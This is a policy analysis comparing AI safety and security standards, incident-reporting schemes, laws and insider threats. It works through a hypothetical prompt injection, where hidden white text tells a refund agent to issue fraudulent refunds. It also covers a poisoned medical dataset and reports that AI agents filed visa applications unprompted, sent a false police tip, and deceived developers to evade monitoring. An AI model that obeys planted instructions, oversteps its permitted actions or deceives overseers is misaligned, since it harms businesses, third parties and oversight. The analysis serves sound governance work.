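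ISO 42001 also requires a separate impact assessment. The company must assess how the deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" of its system could affect individuals, groups and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment. The risk assessment covers what could help or hinder the company's own objectives for AI, while the impact assessment covers the effects on people. For example, a hiring model that rejects qualified women might still fill every vacancy quickly, so a risk assessment based on hiring speed could miss the problem, but the company could still catch it in the impact assessment.

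The impact assessment covers foreseeable misuse, which includes some deliberate harm. For example, a provider should foresee that someone will ask a chatbot in plain words for malicious code, whether that request is classed as a safety or a security problem.

Annex A of ISO 42001 lists 38 controls, covering subjects such as data, testing, event logs, suppliers and how to report concerns. None of them contains the word "safety" or "security". Both words appear in Annex B, which gives advice on carrying out the controls. It suggests safety and security as separate areas in which a company might define roles. It also recommends identifying security threats specific to AI, and gives three examples: data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Prompt injection isn't among the examples, though the list is open-ended.

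Annex C of ISO 42001 lists 11 objectives a company might adopt, including fairness, privacy, robustness, safety and security. Its entry on safety is close to the engineer's definition, but its entry on security notes only that machine learning raises new issues beyond the classical ones. The annex also lists possible sources of risk, including data problems that can affect "safety and robustness". It puts data poisoning, which is an attack, in the same entry as ordinary poor-quality data, which is an accident, because both reach the model through its training data.

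A company doesn't have to adopt any of these objectives, and it can leave out any of the 38 controls if it explains why. BSI therefore goes too far when it writes that ISO 42001 demonstrates that AI systems "are subject to human oversight" and that their decisions can be traced and explained. The standard's text on human oversight is mainly advice. A certificate shows that the company had a process for deciding how much oversight it needed, and that an auditor found evidence that the company followed it.

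### ISO/IEC 27090: attacks on AI systems

ISO/IEC 27090, the newest of the three standards, is more specific about attackers than ISO 42001. Its full title is *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, and it appeared on 14 October 2026. Its stated aim is to help organizations understand the consequences of security threats specific to AI, and to describe how to detect and reduce them. It provides information and advice, so companies don't certify their management systems against it.

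According to the *ISO/IEC 27090* page on ISO27001security, a specialist website run by the company IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack. It devotes about a page to each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and counter it. The attacks include the three that ISO 42001 names, as well as prompt injection and inputs designed to make a trained model err. An annex shows which attacks threaten which assets, and at what stage of a system's life.

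The same page criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents (such as design flaws, bugs and power problems), insiders at the organizations that develop or use AI, and harm to users and third parties, for example when spammers use a working chatbot to learn new tricks. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a post about the final draft, pointed out that the first clause of the main guidance opens with attacks. It asked why the standard was so narrow when people had predicted at least some of the other problems by 2022, when work on it began, but conceded that a standard takes three years or more to produce and that AI changes daily.

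The published scope supports the complaint about accidents, and an earlier draft suggests that the committee made the limit more explicit. The scope in ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a draft of the same standard, covered security "threats and failures", which the final version changed to "threats and compromises". A failure can happen without an attacker, but a compromise normally implies one. The German title of ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the final draft from June, still included *Fehlern* (errors or faults).

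The scope is less clear about insiders. An employee who poisons training data would ordinarily count as a security threat, and nothing in the scope excludes him. The criticism is about how much attention the standard gives to insiders. A company that also follows ISO 27001 would get some help, since that standard's controls include screening staff, limiting their access and disciplining those who break the rules.

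The standard's scope refers to the consequences of security threats without limiting them to the system's owner. It can therefore be read to include harm to third parties, such as a pedestrian endangered when an attacker tampers with a car's vision system. It is much harder to read it as covering a spammer's use of a chatbot, because the spammer uses the chatbot as its maker built it and compromises nothing.

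This is all acceptable in a document about attacks, as long as readers know its limits. A manager who sees "AI" and "threats" in the title and assumes the document is a complete guide to AI risk would make the reverse of the medical-device makers' mistake.

### Separate committees

The split between these documents follows how the committees that write them are divided. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, with subcommittees for different subjects. Subcommittee 27 (SC 27) writes the security standards, including ISO 27001 and ISO 27090, while SC 42 writes the AI standards, including ISO 42001.

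A third group, SC 65A, belongs to IEC alone and deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems, such as a lift's governor, working correctly. Its basic standard is IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Indian edition of a technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats IEC 61508's definitions of safety, harm and risk. These are much the same as the industrial definitions that Fearnley and Habli give.

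ISO 42001 defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. A manager using that definition might list a chatbot's unexpected popularity as a risk, which could confuse a safety engineer. The technical report includes a version of each definition and labels one "functional safety" and the other "organizational". A note in ISO 42001 lets companies use the definition common in their own industry.

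SC 42's technical report notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some forbid its use. It therefore sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra design and testing methods, and for Class III no known method yet reduces the risk enough. The software libraries underneath a neural network can fall into Class I, but the deep-learning model itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

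Security gets a small share of that report. The contents list of the international edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), shows one short subsection on malicious inputs in more than 60 pages. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part of the report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, experts from SC 42 and SC 65A are writing the series in a joint working group, and the guidance will include how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The proposal doesn't name the security committee, SC 27, as a partner.

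The third part, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists it under SC 42, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* lists it under SC 65A.

National standards bodies copy this division between committees. In Britain, a committee on security controls is responsible for ISO 27090, according to the notice for BSI's *Cybersecurity. Artificial intelligence (AI). Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), while the TS 22440 proposal went to the committee on AI. India also has separate committees for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. An expert who wants to influence both kinds of standard has to follow two sets of meetings.

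The documents do refer to one another, as the table shows, but mostly as suggestions.

| Document | Written by | Main concern | Where it sends the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | SC 27 | Information that loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability | Other security and risk standards, none about AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | What AI does to the organization, people and society | ISO 27001 for security, and standards for particular industries |
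| ISO/IEC 27090 | SC 27 | Deliberate attacks on AI systems | ISO 42001 and other AI standards |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | SC 42 | Injury and damage when AI is involved in a safety function | IEC 61508 |

ISO 42001 does the most to connect safety and security. Its Annex D recommends that companies manage safety, security and privacy "holistically", covering AI together with the other parts of a system. It explains that a company that wants to manage security just as thoroughly can also adopt ISO 27001, but ISO 42001 certification doesn't require this. The only other document that ISO 42001 includes in its requirements is a vocabulary of AI terms. ISO 27001 similarly relies on a vocabulary of security terms.

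### American and European documents

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately. Sigman considers it the closest equivalent to ISO 42001 but notes that it has no internationally accepted certification.

In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is AI security in the narrow sense. NIST has also been preparing versions of its standard catalogue of security controls for different uses of AI, including agents.

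The European telecommunications standards body ETSI published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223, on 15 January 2026. It developed from the British government's code of practice on the cyber security of AI. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that the standard sets out 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The threats it addresses include indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read.

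The EU's AI Act puts the division between safety and security into law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and its fifth covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing detailed standards to support the law. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282, covers the fifth paragraph. The two bodies sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026, with a warning on the cover against calling it a European Standard yet.

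CEN and CENELEC gave this work to their AI committee, which has a working group for cybersecurity. The group still borrowed definitions from SC 27. Those of attack, confidentiality and availability come from the security vocabulary behind ISO 27001, and that of data poisoning comes from a draft of ISO 27090. The European draft is more demanding than ISO 42001 or ISO 27090. It sets requirements for testing and documentation, and includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and contain most kinds of attack.

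However, the draft defines attackers narrowly. It takes its definition of AI cybersecurity from the Act, which refers to "malicious third parties", and a company's own employees aren't normally third parties. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the network, to other standards. An annex recommends that companies run an AI management system and add AI to their information-security management.

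### One refund under three standards

A hypothetical case shows how the three ISO standards work together. A shoe retailer has a customer-service agent that reads emails, looks up orders and can refund up to $200 without approval. The retailer's ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates both cover the agent, and its security staff have read ISO 27090. A customer emails a complaint about shoes he plans to keep. Below the complaint, in white text on a white background, he tells the agent to mark the shoes as returned and refund $180. The agent does both, and the trick keeps working when he repeats it from other accounts.

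Under ISO 27001, the risk should have come up in the risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), but somebody has to recognise it as a risk to information. The best argument for classifying it that way is that the returns record lost its integrity when the agent entered a return although no shoes had arrived. However, nobody stole a password or altered the payment system, and the accounts correctly show the refund that the retailer paid.

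Once the retailer sees the risk in this way, it can draw on many controls in ISO 27001. Segregation of duties (control 5.3) implies that whoever judges a claim should not also pay it. The retailer could meet this control with the kind of check that Hong and colleagues recommend, in which ordinary code withholds the money until the warehouse has scanned the shoes. It should also restrict special access rights (8.2), monitor its systems for unusual behaviour (8.16) and test applications for security flaws (8.29).

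An auditor would see the list of risks, the Statement of Applicability, a record of which accounts can issue refunds, some test results and the logs. The logs might not help much. Suppose that 20 of the year's 10,000 refunds were fraudulent and the auditor looked at 25 chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one of the 20 is about:

1 − (1 − 20/10,000)²⁵ ≈ 5%

Even then, the auditor would see a refund below the limit, issued by an account with permission to do so, in reply to a complaint that would look ordinary because the white text wouldn't show on a printout.

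Under ISO 42001, the retailer's risk fits better in the general AI risk assessment (6.1.2), which also counts consequences for the organization. The impact assessment (6.1.4) has to cover foreseeable misuse, but it is about effects on individuals, groups and societies, and here the retailer is the one losing money. The guidance gives data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as examples of attacks, none of which happened here.

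The controls on testing (A.6.2.4) and monitoring (A.6.2.6) could also catch the problem, depending on what the retailer measures. The guidance suggests, for example, measuring the agent's success rate in resolving problems. The fraud would raise that rate, since each false complaint ends quickly with a satisfied customer.

Of the three standards, only ISO 27090 describes this attack by name. The retailer's security staff could look up prompt injection, read roughly a page of advice and start testing the agent with planted instructions. But ISO 27090 gives certification auditors no reason to check whether they had done so, and none of its main clauses covers who should be responsible.

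| Standard | Where the risk should come up | What an auditor would see | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Risk assessment, then controls on duties, access, monitoring and testing | List of risks, Statement of Applicability, access records, test results, logs | The "risk owner", whom the company chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI risk assessment and impact assessment, then controls on testing and monitoring | Both assessments, test criteria, event logs, division of duties with the supplier | "Designated management", whom the company chooses |
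| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on prompt injection | Nothing, since nobody certifies against it | No one named |

Functional safety standards wouldn't fill the gap, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. The European draft defines indirect prompt injection, but the draft applies mainly to high-risk systems, and a refund agent is unlikely to be one.

If the retailer had identified the risk under ISO 27001, it would have had to choose an owner for it, but the standard doesn't specify whether that should be the security chief, the head of customer service or whoever maintains the agent. ISO 42001 requires the retailer to define roles "according to the needs of the organization" and to divide responsibilities with its suppliers. It doesn't require the manager who accepts an AI risk to be the risk owner under ISO 27001, nor does it require the two to compare lists.

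The security chief might therefore list the risk that an intruder takes over the refund account, while the head of customer service lists the risk that the agent misunderstands a complaint. Each signs a sensible plan, but neither has listed the risk that an agent with valid access follows a stranger's instructions. The model's supplier can fairly point out that it never gave the agent power over refunds. An auditor who knew about prompt injection might ask about this risk, but another could find nothing wrong with either list.

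The retailer could fix this by entering the risk on both lists and naming one owner with the authority to change what the agent can do. It could also decide that a few false refunds cost less than checking every parcel. If it recorded that decision, got the right people to approve it and monitored the losses, the fraud would not in itself breach either standard, and the retailer could keep both certificates.

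## What counts as an incident, and who must be told

Safety and security specialists use "incident" for different events, and they disagree about who should read the reports. The shoe retailer has to decide whether to report the refund fraud to anyone, whether or not it keeps its certificates. Most people would call the fraud an incident once the retailer had lost the first $180. But if one of the retailer's own testers had found the white-text trick before any customer did, nobody would have lost anything, and there would be nothing to enter in a database of AI harms. A security team would still record a vulnerability, ask how many other shops use the same agent, and be careful about whom it told.

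### Harm done, or a system put at risk

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls an event an AI incident if the development or use of an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists two other definitions alongside this one. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. AIAAIC, another public collection, counts a sudden event only if it "becomes public" as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so a failure that a company keeps secret does not qualify.

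Security specialists start recording problems earlier. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) takes four terms from cybersecurity. A weakness is a type of fault that someone could exploit, such as a lock design that is easy to pick. A vulnerability is that weakness in a particular system, such as the same lock on a lift's machine room. An attack is someone exploiting the vulnerability, in this case by picking the lock. An incident is any occurrence that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" confidentiality, integrity or availability, even if nobody is hurt.

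Safety reporting has early stages too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a sequence that begins with a flaw in a system, followed by circumstances that expose people to it, and then either a near miss or actual harm. The paper counts near misses as incidents, but a near miss is still an event, such as a brake that slips and then catches, whereas a vulnerability can sit in a system for years while nothing happens.

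In *When it comes to AI incidents*, an essay on the OECD's website, McGregor and Grosse write that "all security incidents are harm events". This fits their examples but not the definition they both adopted in *Mind the Gap*, under which potential jeopardy is enough to make an event a security incident. The theft of a model's weights is a security incident even if the thief never uses them, but the OECD's definition of an incident covers it only if losing a secret counts as harm to property.

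At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) proposed keeping both definitions and giving each its own category. In the first, AI is "the object" of an attack, and an event need only put a system in imminent danger to qualify. In the second, AI is "the subject", and an event qualifies only if misuse or a malfunction has caused harm. A stolen model would count immediately, while a chatbot's dangerous advice would count only if it hurt someone. They planned a separate workstream for each category. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the agency still has to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the responsibilities.

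In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) added the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI.) The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, or only a control incident, as when an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). If an agent misbehaves because of a prompt injection or a deliberately planted back door, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause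 of a control incident.

### How a software flaw gets a number

Security specialists record flaws in ordinary software in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which dates from 1999. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private. The maker, or another organization authorized to issue CVE numbers, assigns one to the flaw, and the maker writes a fix. After an agreed period they publish the record, which names the affected product and versions. For example, CVE-2023-25661 is a flaw in TensorFlow, a software library for building machine-learning models. TensorFlow users can look up the number to check whether their version has the flaw.

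Other projects build on the catalogue. One scores how severe each vulnerability is, and another lists the types of weakness behind them. Bieringer and colleagues note that requesting a CVE number is voluntary and unpaid. The catalogue also depends on US government money, and MITRE, which manages it, warned in April 2025 that this money was running out.

The agreed delay is called coordinated disclosure. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run a program with a flaw that three criminal groups know about. If the researcher published the flaw at once, every other group would learn of it too, and the hospitals could do little except switch the program off. If the maker sends out a fix first and 900 hospitals install it, publication exposes only the other 100 and gives them a reason to hurry. McGregor and Grosse describe security specialists' rule that defenders may as well discuss a vulnerability openly when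 attackers already know about it, but that secrecy is better until there is a patch when few people know.

People who report harm usually want publicity from the start. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that he began the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies were repeating each other's mistakes, and nobody had built a shared record like the one that helped make flying safe. Even a report of an accident can show someone how to cause the same harm deliberately, though publicity seems less risky when no attacker is involved. In one non-security incident from the OECD essay, a traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and British officials fined an unrelated driver. Publishing that story would also show people how to get a neighbour fined. The person filing a report may not be able to tell whether it describes a vulnerability,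 so McGregor and Grosse want a clear way to pass safety incidents on to security staff.

### Attacks on AI fit neither system well

The OECD's common reporting form has 29 fields, including who was harmed and how. Bieringer and colleagues found that none of them covers the attacker or their ability to exploit a weakness. A recipient can judge how bad the harm was but may not know who else is exposed, or whether publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders.

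They think the CVE system suits AI badly too, for several reasons:

- A researcher can inspect public software and confirm a flaw. Companies keep their models and training data secret, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce an attack.
- Most CVE records describe a bug in one product, but an altered input can fool almost any model. A report that a model is vulnerable to such inputs contains little news. It would be more useful to know which known weaknesses attackers really exploit.
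- Unlike most bugs, many attacks on AI have no reliable fix, so the agreed period of secrecy has no natural end.
- The fault may lie in data, weights or code from different suppliers, and proving which one caused the behaviour may be impossible. Each organization can then assume that the problem belongs to someone else.

How serious an attack is also depends on what the model is used for. Making a vision model confuse red with green is dangerous in a car but only a nuisance when the model sorts apples at a supermarket checkout.

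Bieringer and colleagues conclude that applying the existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". This seems too strong for the ordinary code around a model, since the TensorFlow flaw fits the CVE system well. It is more convincing for prompt injection and data poisoning. For such attacks, they suggest that companies collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that developers have time to prepare. If a company can't reveal its model, an independent body could show the same attack working on a public one. This would require knowing the cause of the attack, which is often unknown.

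They also compared nine databases and collections of AI incidents, with these counts as of 25 June 2025.

| Database | Entries | Attacks on AI | Ethical and other non-security incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's AI Incidents Monitor | Over 4,500 | Yes | Yes |
| AIRD | Over 2,000 | Yes | No |
| huntr | Over 1,500 | No, only other software security | No |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
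| Deepfake DB | 200 | No, only harmful uses of AI | No |
| AVID | 53 | Yes | Yes |
| LVE | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Yes | Yes |

Only AIRD was devoted to attacks on AI. Researchers could reproduce the incidents in AIRD, huntr and LVE, but not those in the two large general collections, which rely on news reports and research papers.

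As a remedy, McGregor and Grosse suggest that the OECD either explicitly leave security incidents to a separate process or add security questions that people answer only when an attack is involved. The second option looks safer, because the first works only if whoever files the report already knows there was an attack.

The European standards body ETSI has started on something close to the second remedy. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), published in March, says that drafting it revealed a "basic bifurcation" between the incident information needed for AI safety and for AI security. It lets different organizations publish their own kinds of record and find each other's, an approach derived from a decentralised alternative to CVE. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) turns the OECD's form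 into a common record. The record has 29 fields, not counting the version number. One is for intentionality, but none has a name that refers to an attacker or a vulnerability. ETSI has assigned the needs of AI security to a third part, the "Security Container".

ISO/IEC 25870, the equivalent from ISO and IEC's AI committee, is narrower and less far along. Garris explained in *ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation at the May workshop, that it covers only incidents related to harm. In June, ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still listed it as an approved project with a draft prepared by a working group, which is an early stage for a standard.

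### Half of the recorded incidents are deliberate

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the AI Incident Database's reports, tags about half of them as intentional. An earlier round of the same work, published on the database's site, classified 560 incidents (about 57%) as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 (1%) as other. The intentional share may have risen because of more fraud and more deepfake videos (now the most common purpose of the AI systems in the data), or because the classification method changed.

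"Intentional" here means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone attacked an AI system. It includes fraud committed with a video generator that is working as its maker intended. The main cause can also be an AI rather than a person. In the earlier round, 281 incidents had a human as the main cause and eight had some other cause besides AI, so AI must have been the main cause of at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents. Only 76 of the 988 incidents, under 8%, came under privacy and security, and that category includes accidental leaks.

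A language model classifies the incidents, and MIT reports that the model agrees with a panel of experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. That is reassuring only if experts usually agree. A larger problem is that the database relies on voluntary submissions, so a deepfake of a celebrity is more likely to appear in it than a secretly poisoned model. About 2% of the incidents happened before a system's release, when a security team would hope to find most of its vulnerabilities. MIT itself describes the patterns as indicative.

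### Why companies keep harm off the record

Companies know more than anyone about their own failures, yet McGregor says they have contributed much less than he hoped. He attributes this to liability. A plaintiff in a product defect case has to establish harm, and a candid internal report can help prove it. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction, while the plaintiffs in some 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

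McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with security incidents and label them clearly as such. Governments already help coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this benefits companies as well as the public. Collecting evidence that could make powerful companies liable is politically harder. Once a government has the staff and systems for security incidents, it could use them for safety incidents too.

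McGregor's plan to start with security is realistic, but it would leave many of the tracker's incidents for later. In the earlier round, discrimination and toxic content accounted for 219 incidents, nearly three times as many as privacy and security. Attacks may be scarce in the data partly because companies don't disclose them, which is an argument for the plan. Still, a government that never expanded beyond security would learn little about biased medical models.

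Security reports also carry legal risk. Hoefer points out that an honest account of a control incident shows what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards fell short, and that this information would interest prosecutors as much as other developers.

Wei and Heim consider dividing reports by purpose instead, with one system for learning from failures and another for holding companies accountable. Few systems in the industries they studied try to do both, because people don't volunteer reports to an agency that might fine them. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. A confidential programme like these could accept reports of harm from the start, but companies would need legal protection before they trusted it. In draft guidance on reporting under the AI Act, however, the European Commission (2025) expects a single duty to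 reveal harmful patterns early and establish clear accountability.

### What the laws ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
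- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't mention attackers. An attack counts if it seriously injures someone, but not if the provider stops it in time. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for the most serious ones. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty.

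Other EU laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*, financial firms already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), so the AI Act adds a duty for them only when fundamental rights are involved. A bank reports under the AI Act if its lending model discriminates against applicants, and under DORA if an attacker takes the model offline and the incident is major.

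California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest models and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or altering or stealing them, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, and the third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

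Under SB 53, if a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's model weights, the theft is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. The theft would count immediately under the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the October guidance quotes, because it breached confidentiality. Only SB 53's deception clause applies before anyone is harmed, and it covers the model's behaviour, not theft.

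The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) starts from flaws instead. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not there is malice or harm. The bill would have NIST set up a national database of flaws that people could report to voluntarily. It is more cautious about incidents. NIST would bring experts together to define safety and security incidents so as to "sufficiently differentiate" them, and to consider whether tracking them is worth the cost.

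| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Flaws, and possibly incidents later |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, or a breach of rights | Yes, except for deception by a model | No |
| Weights stolen but not used | Not reportable as a serious incident | Not reportable | The hole that let the thief in could count |
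| Who hears of it | A national authority | California's Office of Emergency Services | A national database |
| Deadline | Normally 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |

The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9333, was introduced on 18 June with sponsors from both parties and went to the science committee. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor, so H.R. 9333 had almost certainly not had a floor vote by then. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

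Other American proposals call for more. PYMNTS reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model that tries to evade human oversight. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers tracking both "security and safety incidents". In October, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the guidance federal agencies published days later is voluntary.

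When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, the timing of the report also depends on how soon the company notices the incident. Hoefer cites a case in which another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. It could have met a 15-day deadline even though the police went more than two months without being told.

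### One poisoned collection of medical advice

In one invented case, someone edits 200 entries in a public collection of medical questions and answers in March. The edited entries say a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood thinner, although the combination can cause serious bleeding. In April, a start-up trains a medical chatbot on the collection. In September, a patient follows the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. In October, an engineer at the start-up finds the edited entries.

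The engineer could request a CVE number, but she would have to say whether the vulnerable product is the collection, the chatbot or the open model that the start-up adapted. She might also struggle to prove that those 200 entries caused the answer. If she got a number for the collection, other companies could check whether they had used the affected version. The record would have no place to describe what happened to the patient, and its severity score would measure damage to the data.

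The AI Incident Database could list the case in September, as soon as the patient's family spoke to a reporter. It would look like an ordinary chatbot mistake then, and MIT's language model would probably classify it as unintentional. That classification might remain unless someone added the engineer's discovery.

ETSI's version of the OECD form does better, because it would let the engineer describe the injury, mark it as intentional and link to the training data. But it has no specific field for who could edit that data, or how.

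The AI Act's definition would cover the injury, because the malfunction led to serious harm to a person's health. But if the chatbot counts as a medical device, the injury is reported under the EU's rules for devices, and the AI Act requires a second report only for a breach of fundamental rights. In either case, a regulator would hear about the injury, but would learn of the poisoning only if the start-up investigated the cause and reported what it found.

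| Record | Earliest possible report | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | March, if anyone noticed the edits | The affected version and the remedy | The patient |
| AI Incident Database | Normally September | The injury and the company's name | Probably the poisoning |
| OECD form, in ETSI's version | September, as an incident | The injury, the intent and a link to the data | The attacker's access and method |
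| EU law | September | The injury, and any correction a regulator orders | The months when the model was poisoned but had hurt nobody |

NIST's proposed categories would have a similar problem. Raunak and Cihon list data poisoning as an attack on AI, but a hospital that saw only the effect on the patient would report a malfunction. The case would have to move from one category to the other in October, seven months after the attack.

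If the engineer had found the edits in April, before the chatbot went on sale, she would have had no serious incident to report under the AI Act and little to submit to a database of harm. But a warning would have done the most good then, because other companies might have been training on the same collection. Of the four records, a CVE entry would help those companies most, but she would also have the most trouble getting one.

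## Insiders: employees and AI agents that misuse the access they were given

The poisoned medical entries that the engineer found were a stranger's edits to a public collection. A colleague who prepared the start-up's training data could have made the same edits without having to get past any defence. Security specialists use the word "insider" for someone who does harm through access that an organization legitimately gave them, and some now apply it to AI agents as well.

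In 2012 a US government task force defined the insider threat as the danger that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) finds two elements in this and similar official definitions. The insider has authorized access to something valuable, such as files, a network or staff, and takes actions that can do damage. An accountant who sells customer records is an insider threat, and so is one who emails them to the wrong address. Official guidance also counts a "special understanding" of the organization as access, so knowing which alarms go unanswered would count.

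Insiders are a problem for both security and safety teams. Security teams built many of their defences against outsiders, and at AI companies they have worried most about theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but that nothing comparable exists for secret changes to a model.

Safety evaluators usually test whether a model does what its developer intended, or whether customers can get it to do what the developer forbade. Both tests rely on the developer meaning well. If an engineer has secretly trained a model to favour him, the model is doing what one of its makers intended.

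### Theft and private use

Security programmes are better prepared for a disloyal employee to steal model weights than to do other kinds of harm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI systems, notes that insiders have valid credentials and know the systems, so they don't need the elaborate break-in that an outsider would.

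The report cites two cases. US prosecutors charged a Chinese national living in California with stealing AI trade secrets from his employer, Google, to start his own company in China. Yahoo sued an engineer for allegedly taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. Neither case involved the weights of a leading model, but some employees have permission to handle those files too. A company can restrict access and also raise an alarm when a large file leaves the network.

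An employee could also use a powerful internal model for private ends without stealing anything. Researchers and testers often need a model with its filters switched off. Suppose one of them uses such a model to break into a former business partner's email. The partner is harmed, but the company's system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability, because the weights stay where they are, nobody has altered the model, and the service keeps running.

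*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats insiders as one of the two main threats from models that companies use internally, partly because these models can greatly increase the damage one person does. The usage-policy staff who watch for abuse by customers have the skills to catch an employee who misuses a model, but they can do so only if the company also lets them see what their colleagues ask its models to do.

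### The change to Grok's instructions

The best publicly documented case involves altering a model's instructions. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message, so editing it changes the model's behaviour at once, without retraining.

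xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes at length, said that the unauthorized change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of those claims.

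Users noticed because Grok posts its replies in public. The replies on this subject stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published its statement, in which it didn't say whether its own systems had detected anything.

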